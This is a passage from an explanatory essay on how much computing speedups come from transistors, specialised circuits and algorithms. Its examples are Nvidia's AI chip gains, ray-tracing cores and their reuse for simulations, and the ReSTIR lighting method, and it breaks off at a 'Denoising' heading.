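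Improving the same unit again therefore brings much less. Rays now take only 9% of the shorter frame, and tracing them another ten times faster would speed up the frame by about 9%. Faster ray tracing alone could make the whole frame five times faster only if rays had taken at least 80% of the original time. Smaller transistors reach this limit more slowly because they speed up most parts of the frame at once.

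The law assumes that the task stays the same. If a game developer spends the saved time on more detail, as Pixar does, and traces ten times as many rays, the frame rate will not rise.

Amdahl's law also applies to AI chips. When a language model generates an answer, the chip must read all the model's parameters from memory for each token. Dally pointed out that a chip serving a single user uses each parameter it reads for only one multiplication. Faster tensor cores hardly help, since most of the time goes into reading memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* describes memory as having improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, which doubles roughly every 2.3 years, so reading memory takes up a growing share of the time.

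### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff wanted to know how much of the progress in special chips came from clever design and how much from better transistors. They collected the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and used them to model what a chip can physically do, given its manufacturing process, area, clock speed and power limit. They then divided the actual improvement by the improvement that the model predicted:

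$$\text{return on specialisation} = \frac{\text{measured gain}}{\text{gain expected from the physical chip}}$$

A return of 1 means that a new chip improves on an old one by exactly as much as expected from its better transistors. Any gain above that is credited to specialisation.

Bitcoin mining was the clearest case. Miners run a fixed calculation, called a hash, on one trial input after another until the result meets a target. They first used ordinary CPUs, then GPUs, and finally chips built only for hashing. The table shows the results for these chips and three other comparisons. The middle column is the measured gain divided by the return.

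| Comparison | Measured gain | Gain expected from the physical chip | Return on specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin chips, hashes per second per unit of area, 2012–2016 | 510 times | 307 times | 1.7 |
| Video decoder chips, pixels per second, 2006–2017 | 64 times | more than 64 times | below 1 |
| GPUs, frame rate in *Crysis 3*, 2011–2017 | 4.2 times | 4.4 times | 0.95 |
| GPUs, frame rate in *Grand Theft Auto V*, 2011–2017 | 5.1 times | 4.0 times | 1.27 |

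Most of the progress came from transistors. The best video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the earliest one and ran at a higher clock speed. Across 24 games and a longer run of GPU generations, frame rates rose by a factor of 13 to 16, of which specialisation contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6.

The table leaves out the largest gain from specialisation, which came with the first Bitcoin mining chips. The best Bitcoin chips did about 600,000 times as many hashes per unit of area as the AMD processor that Fuchs and Wentzlaff used as a baseline. The first mining chips accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and little of that early gain came from better transistors, because those chips used an old 130-nanometre process. Later designs had little left to improve, because the calculation is fixed and a circuit can do it in only a limited number of ways.

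Younger fields had more room for improvement. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied the image-recognition network AlexNet running on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. Performance rose 24-fold and the return reached as much as 6, while researchers were still finding better ways to arrange the work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as well.

They then projected how good chips could get once transistors stopped shrinking, which they assumed would happen at 5 nanometres. They called this limit the accelerator wall. Graphics would improve by another 1.4 to 2.5 times, and Bitcoin mining by another 2 to 20 times. Manufacturers have since moved on to 3 nanometres, so they got the date wrong, but their argument for a wall does not depend on it.

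The return on specialisation includes improvements in algorithms and programming tools as well as in circuits. For example, Hanke (2016), in *AsicBoost*, described a way to reorganise the steps of Bitcoin mining so that a chip needs fewer circuits for the same hashes, which makes mining about 20% cheaper. The study's measure of the return on specialisation would include this algorithmic improvement.

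The method probably also overstates the contribution of transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff noted that keeping the return at 1 is difficult, since designers have to find new ways to use each larger supply of transistors. The study tested games on cards from 2011 to 2017, so it leaves out the circuits that changed graphics and AI most, including the ray-tracing units that Nvidia introduced in 2018.

### Nvidia's fivethousandfold gain

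Dally has broken down the gains in Nvidia's own chips by source, and transistors seem to matter far less in his account. He compares the K20X, a 2012 GPU that could do about 4 trillion operations per second, with the 2024 B200, which can do about 20,000 trillion, or about 5,000 times as many. The breakdown comes from his 2024 slides, and his 2026 lecture repeats the total and the main factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
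|---|---|
| Narrower numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing process, from 28 nanometres to 4 | 3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| Two chips in one package | 2 |
| All together | 4,800 |

Dally's factor of 3 looks low next to the Bitcoin chips' 307, partly because he credits manufacturing only with the improvement in work per watt, whereas Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit it with everything that more and faster transistors make possible. Nvidia lists 7.1 billion transistors for the K20X and 208 billion for the B200, about 29 times as many. Dividing the gain of 5,000 by 29 leaves a gain of about 170 per transistor. Narrower numbers and skipped zeros account for a factor of 64, so less than a factor of 3 remains for everything else, including higher clock speeds. The wider instructions need the extra transistors.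 This calculation is rough, and a power limit would reduce the credit due to transistors, but the disagreement about the chips is smaller than it looks.

The 5,000 also overstates what most users get, because it compares peak speeds. It includes a factor for skipping zeros, which applies only if a developer has trained the network so that half of its parameters are zero, in a set pattern. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, writes that no one uses this, and that it doubles Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 from the real 989 trillion FLOPS to 1,979 trillion. The 5,000 also includes a factor for putting two chips in one package, of which Dally said "we kind of cheated a little bit". Without these two factors, the gain is about 1,250 times.

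Dally's slides give the same 1,250 as the gain in energy efficiency, which means the newer chip uses about four times as much power. Peak speeds, however, leave out improvements in software. Dally said that six months of software tuning alone made the H100 2.5 to 3 times faster on a standard set of AI tests.

### Are narrower numbers better hardware?

Nearly all the uncertainty in the rest of Dally's table is in the largest factor. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.3 years for 32-bit arithmetic gives an improvement of about 37 times over twelve years. Dally gets 5,000 times, largely because he counts a 4-bit operation in 2024 as equal to a 32-bit one in 2012.

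A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the computer has to round every parameter of a network to one of them. In Dally's example, the parameters lie between −0.8 and 0.8, and most are close to zero. Spreading the 16 values evenly over that range puts them about 0.11 apart, and most of the parameters round to the same two or three values. If the computer instead spreads the 16 values between −0.2 and 0.2 and rounds anything outside that range to −0.2 or 0.2, the gaps shrink to about 0.03. The few large parameters become less accurate and the many small ones become more accurate. Dally said that choosing the best cut-off makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

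Nvidia's 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so that each group gets a range that suits it. The factor takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per number.

These rounding methods are algorithms that could run on any computer. On the K20X, though, they would speed up little except reading from memory, because that chip has no 4-bit multipliers and would have to convert the numbers to 32 bits before using them. The B200 has 4-bit multipliers, but using them with simple rounding would give worse answers, so the full gain requires both the circuits and the rounding methods.

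The gains from narrower numbers are most fairly credited to both chip designers, who made narrow arithmetic fast, and researchers, who made it accurate enough to use. In the identity for running time, these gains count as hardware, because the number of operations stays the same while the peak speed rises. They also seem to fall outside the definition of an algorithmic improvement, because a 4-bit calculation gives a less accurate result. But people who use a neural network rarely care about the exact products inside it, so if it still labels pictures or writes text equally well, they have the same result in less time. Someone who compares two chips should therefore check that the answers are equally good, as well as counting operations.

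Using fewer bits per number can still bring gains. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's Rubin chips, which began shipping in 2026, have a tensor core that works with 3-bit numbers and a programmable look-up table. Dally said that going from 32 bits to 16 was "really easy", but he expects going below 4 to be harder.

### When the hardware changes which algorithm wins

Better hardware can also change which algorithm is best. In rasterisation, a scene's triangles overlap on the screen, so the computer has to find which one is in front at each pixel. Many early programs sorted the shapes by distance or worked through the screen row by row, tracking which shapes crossed each row.

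In 1974 Edwin Catmull, then a graduate student at the University of Utah, described a simpler method, now called the depth buffer. The computer stores a distance for every pixel, which starts out very large. Whenever it draws a triangle, it compares the triangle's distance at each pixel with the stored one. If the triangle is nearer, the computer replaces the pixel's colour and stored distance with the triangle's. It can therefore draw the triangles in any order, without sorting them.

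The drawback of the depth buffer was the memory it needed. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 16 bits of distance each needs half a megabyte, and a program on the PDP-11, a common laboratory computer of the time, could address only 64 kilobytes. In a survey that same year, Ivan Sutherland, Robert Sproull and Robert Schumacker dismissed the approach as far too expensive. Memory then became thousands of times cheaper, and by the late 1990s graphics cards for home users had circuits for the depth comparison. The depth buffer for a 4K frame takes about 33 megabytes today, roughly a thousandth of the memory on an RTX 5090. The algorithm had hardly changed, and even in 1974 it would have needed fewer operations than other methods for complicated scenes.

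### Special circuits that lost

A special circuit can also lose to a general one. In the 1980s, many AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language in which the same variable can hold a number, a word or a list. An ordinary computer running Lisp has to check that two values are numbers before adding them. Companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, which stored a label with every value and checked the labels during the addition, so the check took no extra time.

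Lisp machines were expensive and only thousands were sold, while makers of general processors could spread their costs over millions of chips. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations ran Lisp about as fast for much less money, partly because better compilers removed many of the run-time type checks. The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987.

A more recent example is the rasterisation circuits in GPUs, which were designed for triangles that cover many pixels. They accept only a few triangles at a time, and they colour pixels in two-by-two blocks, which wastes most of the colouring work when a triangle covers a single pixel. Detailed modern scenes contain millions of triangles that small.

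Epic Games, which makes the Unreal Engine, avoids the problem with a system called Nanite. It sends large triangles to the rasterisation circuit, but draws tiny ones with a program that runs on the GPU's general arithmetic units. Brian Karis, who led the work, reported in 2021 that the program was about three times faster on average than the circuit. The program still uses a depth buffer. It packs the distance and the triangle's identity into one 64-bit number, with the distance first, and a single instruction keeps the number for the nearer triangle.

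T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland had described this movement between circuits and programs in *On the Design of Display Processors* (1968). Early computer displays could only plot points, and on the IBM 704 each point took 140 microseconds of the main processor's time. The screen went dark whenever the processor did something else. Designers therefore added a circuit that read a list of points from memory and plotted them by itself.

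Myer and Sutherland then kept adding functions to the display circuit. The letter A appeared in many places, so they let the circuit reuse a stored pattern at a new position. Drawing lines took too much of the main processor's time, so they added arithmetic, and then conditional branching. Eventually the display circuit was a complete computer, and they felt compelled to add a second, simpler processor to help it, which also began to grow. They called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation".

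Graphics chips have also moved back and forth between specialised and general designs. In the 1990s, their circuits could do little except draw triangles in a fixed way. Over the next decade, Nvidia and its competitors made them programmable, until researchers could use them for calculations unrelated to graphics. Nvidia then added specialised circuits for tensor calculations and ray tracing, while Epic's programmers moved the drawing of small triangles from a circuit back into software.

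### Who can afford a special chip

The fate of the Lisp machine depended on how quickly general chips were improving. If general chips double in speed every two years, a specialised chip that is twice as fast loses its lead in two years, and one that is ten times as fast loses it in less than seven. The company has to earn back the cost of the design before the lead is gone. If doubling takes nine years, a company whose chip is twice as fast has nine years to do so.

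Neil Thompson, who also co-wrote the study of algorithm families, and Svenja Spanuth have worked out what this means for buyers. In 2000–2004, for an application with a market of about 83,000 processors, a specialised chip had to be 100 times faster to be worth making. In 2008–2013, it had to be only twice as fast. A user quotes these numbers in the forum thread *specialized processors are seemingly overtaking general purpose chips*, in a passage apparently taken from their work. The required speedup fell mostly because general processors were improving more slowly, not because specialised chips had become 50 times better.

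Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, expect the gap between the two kinds of chip to widen. Their 2019 research brief describes how, for decades, each improvement in general processors brought in new customers, whose money paid for the next improvement. When the customers with the most demanding work switch to special chips, general processors lose that funding and improve even more slowly, which gives the next group of customers a reason to leave. They predict a "fast lane" of applications with powerful special chips and a "slow lane" of applications that must rely on general processors.

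An application can get specialised chips without a large market. Bitcoin miners could pay for their own because each hash had a price and the calculation never changed, so a new algorithm would not make the chips useless. They also started with a cheap, old manufacturing process and moved to newer ones as the money came in. Applications with few users and changing methods lack both the direct income and the fixed calculation.

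Some of these applications can use a chip whose development another market has paid for. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the network whose success started the current wave of AI, in about two weeks on two Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia had designed those chips mainly for video games and scientific computing. Dally pointed out that the algorithms AlexNet used had existed since the 1980s.

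## Ray-tracing cores, an algorithm built into a chip

Dedicated hardware for ray tracing also came decades after the algorithm. Rubin and Whitted described the bounding volume hierarchy in 1980, but hardly any games traced rays before 2018, when Nvidia began to sell graphics cards with circuits for searching this hierarchy. Older GPUs could trace rays with ordinary programs, so the value of the new circuits depends on how much faster they are than those programs.

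### Tracing rays with ordinary programs

A GPU runs many copies of a program, called threads, in groups. On Nvidia GPUs, each group has 32 threads, which all carry out the same instruction at the same time. In ray tracing, each thread follows its own ray, and soon some threads are still testing boxes while others have reached triangles. The group can run only one of these steps at a time, so the threads that need the other step sit idle.

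In *Understanding the Efficiency of Ray Traversal on GPUs* (2009), Aila and Laine used a simulator to work out the maximum speed of such a program. They recorded every step each ray needed, counted the instructions, and calculated how long Nvidia's GTX 285 would take if its memory delivered data instantly. The calculation allowed for idle threads, which were common. In a model of a conference room, only 42% of threads were busy during the box steps for diffuse rays, which scatter in all directions off a matt surface. Even with this allowance, the fastest known programs ran 1.5 to 2.5 times slower than the simulated limit.

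The fault lay in the circuit that gives out work to the arithmetic units, not in slow memory. Nvidia had designed the circuit for jobs of similar length, and a few long-running rays could block it while other parts of the chip were idle. Two results pointed away from memory. Rays from neighbouring pixels read nearly the same parts of the tree, while diffuse rays read from all over it, so slow memory should have held diffuse rays further below their limit, but it didn't. Aila and Laine also tried a version of the program that should have been about 20% slower, and it ran almost as fast. That version happened to shorten the slowest groups of rays by about 30%.

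Aila and Laine bypassed the circuit by starting only enough threads to fill the chip and keeping them running. When a group of threads completes its rays, it takes the next batch from a shared counter. In the conference room, this raised the speed for rays from the viewer's eye from 88 million to 136 million a second, against a limit of 167 million. Diffuse rays went from 45 million to 62 million, against a limit of 81 million. The rays still needed the same box and triangle tests, so in the identity for running time, the whole gain came from using a larger share of the chip's peak.

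Aila, Laine and Karras (2012) repeated the measurements on two newer generations of cards, in an addendum with the same title. The table shows their results for diffuse rays in the conference room, which has 283,000 triangles.

| Graphics card | Diffuse rays (millions per second) | Peak speed (billion FLOPS) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 285 | 60.9 | 779 | 159 |
| GTX 480 | 126.1 | 1,344 | 179 |
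| GTX 680 | 245.4 | 3,090 | 192 |

Over the three generations, ray-tracing speed and peak arithmetic speed both rose about fourfold, while memory speed rose by only a fifth. (The peak for the GTX 285 is a realistic upper bound, because the official figure is almost impossible to reach.) Arithmetic speed therefore limited ray tracing, and most of the arithmetic went into testing rays against boxes.

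To test a ray against a box, the computer first calculates how far along the ray each of the box's six faces lies. With some values prepared in advance, this takes one multiply-and-subtract instruction per face. In each dimension, the ray enters at the nearer face and exits at the farther one, so any part of the ray inside the box lies between the latest of the three entries and the earliest of the three exits. Finding these two points, and comparing them with the ends of the ray, takes 12 instructions that each pick the smaller or larger of two numbers. A final comparison checks that the ray enters before it leaves, bringing the total to 19 instructions.

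The shortest walk through the 20-level tree described earlier therefore needs about 760 instructions, not counting those that fetch the boxes from memory and keep the list of places to return to. Nvidia's GPUs had an obscure instruction that could do two of the smaller-or-larger steps at once. Using it cut the 19 instructions to 13, but made the whole program only 10% faster on the GTX 480 and 5% faster on the GTX 680.

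The shared counter had doubled the speed of the GTX 285, but it brought no gain on the GTX 480 because Nvidia had improved the circuit that gives out work. A job had moved from a program into a circuit, which is a small turn of Myer and Sutherland's wheel.

These speeds were still too low for games. At 4K and 60 frames a second, the GTX 680 could trace about half a diffuse ray per pixel in the conference room, even if it did nothing else. In San Miguel, a scene with 11 million triangles, it traced 59 million rays a second, or one ray for every eight pixels.

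### Chips that came too early

Engineers had built ray-tracing chips long before this. In 1997 the British start-up Advanced Rendering Technology (ART) announced the AR250, which put a whole ray-tracing engine on one chip. It sold the chips inside the RenderDrive, a rack-mounted machine that studios and designers could connect to their network to produce finished images. *HPG2018 RenderDrive* (2018), a High-Performance Graphics retrospective on the product, attributes the company's modest success to a lack of customers. People who render images overnight can instead buy additional ordinary computers and use them for other work during the day.

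Researchers at Saarland University in Germany aimed at moving pictures instead. Their SaarCOR design of 2002 took in a scene and a camera position and produced the finished image. In 2005 they presented the RPU, which let programmers write their own code for colouring surfaces. *Examination of the Nvidia RTX*, by Sanzharov, Gorbonosov and colleagues, notes that both designs traced rays through the tree in packets, a method that can lose much of its speed when the rays scatter. Rays scatter most in soft lighting and blurred reflections, which are among the effects that rasterisation imitates worst.

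Caustic Graphics, which three former Apple engineers founded in 2006, designed its chips to sort scattered rays into groups that needed the same data. Its R2500 card went on sale in 2013 with two chips that could each trace up to 50 million scattered rays a second. The GTX 680, a year older, could trace between 59 million and 245 million diffuse rays a second with an ordinary program, depending on the scene. Caustic's chips used far less power and were made on an old 90-nanometre process, but the R2500 could not run games. Imagination Technologies bought Caustic in 2010 and later combined the design with a GPU for phones and showed test chips. Sanzharov and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the combined design was still not available.

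Like the makers of Lisp machines, Caustic was competing with general chips that doubled in speed every generation. It also had a problem of its own, because players had no reason to buy a ray-tracing card without games that used it, and studios had no reason to write games for a card nobody owned.

Nvidia could avoid this because people would buy its new card anyway to play the games they already had. The card included the ray-tracing circuits, which spread their design cost over a large market. Microsoft also released a standard programming interface for ray tracing in 2018, so a studio could write its code once for every maker's cards.

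### What an RT core does

Nvidia's 2018 chips consist of many identical blocks, each with 64 general arithmetic units, eight tensor cores and one RT core. The RTX 2080 Ti, the largest card for home users, has 68 blocks. To trace a ray, a block goes through these steps:

1. A program on the general units chooses where the ray starts and which way it goes, for example from a point on a wall towards a lamp.
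2. The program sends the ray to the RT core.
3. The RT core walks down the tree on its own. It loads the boxes, tests them, chooses where to go next and remembers which boxes to come back to.
4. When it reaches a box with triangles in it, a second circuit in the core tests the ray against them.
5. The core returns the nearest hit, or reports that there was none, and a program on the general units works out the colour. That program may send out more rays.

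While the core searches, the general units can do other work. AnandTech's *Turing RT Cores* estimates that the same search takes an ordinary program thousands of instructions per ray, which is consistent with the minimum of 760 for the box tests alone.

The general units do everything else. They build the tree, update it when something moves, calculate colours, and clean up the grain that comes from tracing only a few rays per pixel.

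Programmers gave up a good deal of control in exchange. They can use the RT core only through one of three libraries, from Microsoft, Nvidia or the Khronos Group, an industry body that sets graphics standards. The core accepts only one kind of tree, and Nvidia has not published how the tree is laid out in memory. As a result, outsiders can no longer improve the search by rearranging it, as Aila and Laine did. Programmers can still decide which rays to trace, tell the core to stop at the first hit (which is enough for a shadow), and divide the scene into separate trees for separate objects. They can also define shapes other than triangles, such as perfect spheres, but the general units then have to test each ray against those shapes.

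In AMD's 2020 design, circuits test whether a ray hits boxes and triangles, but a program on the general-purpose units decides where in the tree to go next. This is slower, but it lets programmers change how the search works. Intel's 2022 cards run the whole search in circuits, as Nvidia's do. Phone chips from Arm, Qualcomm and Apple gained ray-tracing circuits in 2022 and 2023.

### Ten billion rays a second

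Nvidia said at the launch that the RTX 2080 Ti could trace 10 billion rays a second, against 1.1 billion for the GTX 1080 Ti, its predecessor without RT cores. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Turing Architecture Explored*, both numbers are averages over several test scenes rather than theoretical peaks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the RT cores, though, because the newer chip is also 60% larger and its general units are about a quarter faster.

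To measure the effect of the RT cores separately from the rest of the card, Salmon and McIntosh-Smith of the University of Bristol tested the same two cards with Nvidia's ray-tracing mode on and off in *Exploiting Hardware-Accelerated Ray Tracing for Monte Carlo Particle Transport with OpenMC*. Their program drew five models thousands of times, tracing one ray per pixel and doing as little colouring as possible, at resolutions from 960 × 540 to 15,360 × 8,640. The models ranged from a cube with 12 triangles to a statue of a dragon with 7.2 million.

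At the highest resolution, switching the mode on made the RTX 2080 Ti 4.6 times faster on average. The card traced more than 12 billion rays a second for the dragon and for a statue of a laughing Buddha, which confirms Nvidia's number. The paper notes that Nvidia had used the same two models for its advertising.

A ball of tangled hair gained the most, at 11.8 times, and 15.6 times at the lowest resolution. It has fewer than half as many triangles as the dragon but was by far the slowest model to draw. A ray that misses one strand passes through the boxes of many others, so the search takes up nearly all of the time. The cube needs almost no searching, and most of its time goes into starting rays and storing pixels, which the RT cores do not speed up. If 4.6 is a simple average, the other four models averaged a gain of only about 2.8 times.

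Only part of this gain comes from the circuits, because the mode also switches on a better way of running ray-tracing programs. That method sped up the older card too, although that card has no RT cores.

Scaling up the 2012 measurements in proportion to peak FLOPS gives 0.9 to 1.6 billion rays a second for the GTX 1080 Ti running an ordinary program on the conference room scene, a range that includes Nvidia's figure of 1.1 billion. The same method gives 1.1 to 2 billion for the general units of the RTX 2080 Ti, and slides by Salmon and McIntosh-Smith give 1 to 2 billion for that card without its RT cores. So the RT cores made tracing five to ten times faster on scenes that suit them. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.3 years for arithmetic speed, general units would have needed another five to eight years to catch up.

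Sanzharov and colleagues compared the RT cores of the RTX 2070, a cheaper card, with an open-source program that uses only the general units. In a small scene the RT cores were 2.4 times faster for rays from the eye, which travel close together, and 4.6 times faster for scattered ones. In a scene of many hairballs they were four to five times faster for both. The open-source program is a useful baseline because it ran almost twice as fast as Nvidia's own software on the GTX 1070, which has no RT cores. Measuring the gain against Nvidia's software alone may therefore overstate it.

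They concluded that the main benefit of Nvidia's design is faster access to scattered data in memory, although they could only infer this from timings. If so, the bottleneck has moved since 2012, when it was arithmetic. *Mach-RT* (Vasiou, Shkurko and colleagues, 2020) also describes access to main memory as the bottleneck in ray tracing and proposes a design with several chips to reduce it. Amdahl's law would predict this, because once a circuit does the box tests in almost no time, most of the remaining time goes into loading the boxes.

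### How much of the frame is ray tracing

Ten billion rays a second is about 20 rays for each pixel of a 4K screen at 60 frames a second. Film studios often use hundreds or thousands per pixel. Nvidia warned developers in its description of the chip not to expect hundreds, and reaching 20 would require the card to spend the entire frame tracing easy rays. In tests by Sanzharov and colleagues, the RTX 2070 traced between 210 million and 561 million scattered rays a second, or about half a ray to one ray per pixel at the same resolution and frame rate.

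Games therefore use ray tracing selectively. In what Nvidia calls hybrid rendering, the computer finds what is visible at each pixel by rasterisation, which is much faster than tracing a ray. It then traces rays from those surfaces for reflections and shadows. Developers can save more time by tracing reflections only on surfaces above a certain shininess.

Suppose a game traces three rays per pixel in 4K, or 25 million per frame, and everything else in the frame takes 10 milliseconds. At 1.1 billion rays a second, tracing takes 22.6 milliseconds and the game runs at about 31 frames a second. At 10 billion rays a second, tracing takes 2.5 milliseconds and the game runs at 80 frames a second, so making tracing nine times faster makes the game 2.6 times faster.

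Reviewers of graphics cards usually publish a game's frame rates with ray tracing on and off, and the difference sets an upper limit on how much the game could gain from faster RT cores. A game that runs at 100 frames a second without ray tracing and 60 with it takes an extra 6.7 milliseconds per frame for ray tracing. Even infinitely fast cores could not raise its frame rate above 100, and they would probably leave it well below that, because the 6.7 milliseconds also include updating the tree, colouring whatever the rays hit and removing the grain.

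The most demanding games go beyond hybrid rendering and follow each ray through several bounces, a technique called path tracing. In 2025 an RTX 5090 ran the path-traced mode of *Cyberpunk 2077* at only around 30 frames a second in 4K without upscaling. After a bounce, neighbouring rays can land on skin, glass and concrete, which need different colouring programs, so the threads in a group again wait for each other. Nvidia's 2022 cards added a feature that regroups rays by the program they need next. It speeds up the general units, which suggests that by then the RT cores were often no longer the slowest part.

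The price of a given effect still fell quickly. According to Electronic Design's *NVIDIA RTX 3080* (2024), Nvidia demonstrated real-time ray tracing in early 2018 on a $50,000 computer with four of its largest GPUs. By the end of that year, a single RTX 2080 Ti could produce the same kinds of reflections and shadows for about $1,200.

### Other problems, dressed up as rays

The RT core can only find where a line meets a triangle or a box, but other problems have the same form. Salmon and McIntosh-Smith were mainly interested in OpenMC, a program from MIT that simulates neutrons moving through a nuclear reactor. At every step, OpenMC has to find which part of the reactor a neutron is in and how far it can fly before it reaches the next surface. The program gets both from a ray sent out from the neutron. If the ray crosses a part's surface an odd number of times before it leaves the model,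 the neutron is inside that part, and the first crossing gives the distance.

Salmon and McIntosh-Smith moved about 50,000 lines of code to the GPU and simulated a million neutrons in each of their five models, treating the dragon and the others as solid uranium. With the RT cores, the simulation ran between 2 and 20 times faster, with an average of 6.0. The hairball again gained most, since the ray has to continue through every strand. Without it, the average gain is about 2.5, if 6.0 is a plain average. The better software made the GTX 1080 Ti, which has no RT cores, 1.6 times faster, so for most of the models the circuits themselves may have less than doubled the speed. Salmon and McIntosh-Smith did not have access to real reactor models, which could behave differently.

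In *RTX Beyond Ray Tracing*, Wald, Usher and colleagues (2019) worked on locating a point in a simulation, a problem that involves no lines. Scientists often store a simulation of, say, an ocean current as millions of tetrahedra, which are pyramids with four triangular faces. To find the water temperature at a point, the computer first has to find the tetrahedron that contains that point. The usual program walks down a tree of boxes and tests whether the point is inside each one.

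An RT core does not accept points, so Wald and colleagues first represented each point as an extremely short ray. The core found the boxes around the point, and a program on the general units checked the tetrahedra inside them. On cards with RT cores, this method searched faster than the ordinary program, but it was slower when they used it to draw images, perhaps because the work kept passing between the core and the general units. They then gave the core the faces of the tetrahedra as ordinary triangles and labeled each face with the numbers of the two tetrahedra it separates. A ray in any direction from the point soon hits a face, and the side it hits shows which tetrahedron the point is in, so the core does nearly all of the search.

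They ran both programs on the Titan RTX, which has RT cores, and on the Titan V, an earlier card with similar general speed but no RT cores. These are the results for the ocean data, with 36 million tetrahedra and one search at the centre of each.

| Searches per second | Titan V (no RT cores) | Titan RTX (RT cores) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search for points | 971 million | 799 million |
| Search with rays and triangles | 397 million | 2,310 million |

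Replacing only the old card or only the old program would have reduced speed. Using rays made the Titan V less than half as fast, because following a ray takes more work than looking up a point, and the ordinary program gained nothing from the RT cores. Changing both gave a speed-up of 2.4. The pattern was weaker when the points came in random order, and in one of those tests the ray program was faster even on the Titan V. When Wald and colleagues built the search into a program that draws images of the data, it produced them 1.5 to 4 times faster on cards with RT cores. The cards also used about 20% less power than with the ordinary program.

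Researchers have since found similar ways to turn other problems into ray tracing. To find all the points within a metre of a given one, a program can put a box two metres wide around every point and send a very short ray from the given one. Every box that contains the ray belongs to a possible neighbour, and a quick distance check removes those in the corners. A database can represent each record as a small triangle, placed along a line according to the record's number. A ray across the line finds one record, and a ray along it finds all the records in a range. The computer has to update or rebuild the tree before it can find new records.

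Ray-tracing cores do not help with problems that have no tree to search. Salmon and McIntosh-Smith concluded that a program will benefit from them only if it spends much of its time tracing large numbers of straight lines through large models made of triangles.

### Is it hardware or an algorithm?

By the definitions used so far, an RT core is a hardware improvement, because it tests the same kinds of boxes and triangles as an ordinary program, but faster. The improvement hardly shows up in peak FLOPS, the usual measure of a chip's speed, which is only a quarter higher for the RTX 2080 Ti than for the GTX 1080 Ti. It appears in the identity for running time only if we count box and triangle tests instead of FLOP.

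The core would be nearly useless without the tree, however. If each of the 10 billion rays takes 50 tests, the cores perform 500 billion tests a second. At that rate, drawing the 1.1 million triangles of the earlier example in 4K, with one ray per pixel and no tree, would take 9.1 trillion tests, or about 18 seconds per frame. With the tree, it takes less than a millisecond. The tree therefore makes drawing this scene about 22,000 times faster, and the circuit makes it another five to ten times faster.

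The circuit still mattered. The tree had been available for 38 years, but the circuit's final speedup of five to ten times made it possible to trace a few rays per pixel in the time a game has for each frame.

Nvidia could safely build the tree into a chip because programmers had spent those decades finding out which kind worked best. A rival, the kd-tree, divides the space in the scene instead of grouping the objects, and RayCore, a 2014 design for mobile chips, had circuits for it. But games are full of moving objects, and when something moves, the computer usually has to rebuild a kd-tree instead of just refitting the boxes. Building kd-trees into millions of graphics cards might therefore have been a mistake.

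Building the bounding volume hierarchy into RT cores has made it harder to replace. Anyone who invents a better tree has to search it with the chip's general-purpose units, so the search must take a fifth to a tenth as many steps to match the speed of the RT cores.

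## Neural upscaling, which estimates pixels instead of computing them

Even with RT cores, a game can trace only a few rays per pixel, so the image looks grainy. Game developers reduce the grain by choosing rays better and estimating what more rays would have shown. In 2018 they also began using neural networks to estimate most of the pixels in an image, and they later used them to produce whole frames.

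### Why few rays give a grainy picture

Suppose a large lamp lights a wall, and a chair hides half of the lamp from one point on the wall. That point should have half its full brightness. To work this out, the computer sends a ray from the wall to a random spot on the lamp. A single ray either reaches the lamp or hits the chair, so the pixel comes out fully lit or black, and the pixel next to it may come out the other way by chance. Averaging several rays brings the result closer to one half. The typical error with *N* rays, as a share of full brightness, is

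$$\text{error} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{N}}$$

One ray per pixel gives an error of 50%, 100 rays give 5%, and 2,500 rays give 1%. An RTX 2080 Ti can trace at most 20 rays per pixel in 4K, which leaves an error of about 11%. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of rays, a chip that traces rays a hundred times faster reduces it only tenfold.

### Choosing better rays

A city street at night may have thousands of lamps, most of them too far from a given pixel to matter. Rays towards random lamps are then mostly wasted. In 2020 Benedikt Bitterli and colleagues at Dartmouth College and Nvidia published a method called ReSTIR, which finds useful lamps without tracing many rays:

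1. For each pixel, the computer picks some lamps at random, for example 32, and calculates how much light each would send if nothing stood in the way.
2. It keeps one of them, with a chance in proportion to that amount. If three lamps would send 1, 2 and 7 units of light, it keeps the third 70% of the time. It has to store only the current choice, a running total and a count.
3. It combines this choice with the choices it made for nearby pixels and for the same spot in the previous frame, again favouring the lamps that send more light.
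4. It traces a ray to the lamp that is left. If the ray arrives, the pixel gets the average brightness that all the candidates together suggest. Otherwise it stays dark.

With 32 candidates per pixel and five neighbours, a single ray benefits from 192 candidates, and earlier frames add many more. The same lamps usually light neighbouring pixels, so sharing the choices reduces accuracy only slightly.

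Bitterli and colleagues compared ReSTIR with the best earlier methods at equal error and found it 6 to 60 times faster. A simpler version was 35 to 65 times faster, but it lost some light, making parts of the picture too dark. On a GPU, the method drew scenes with up to 3.4 million moving, glowing triangles in under 50 milliseconds per frame, with at most eight rays per pixel. A 2021 extension by Yaobin Ouyang and colleagues handles light that bounces between surfaces. With one light path per pixel, it cut the average squared error by a factor of 9.3 to 166. Squared error falls in proportion to the number of paths, so getting the same reduction by tracing more paths would take about 9 to 166 times as many.

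The first version of ReSTIR fits the definition of an algorithmic improvement well. Its average over many frames is the correct picture, and it gets equally close to that picture with far fewer operations. The simpler version gets part of its speed by accepting a wrong average.

### Denoising

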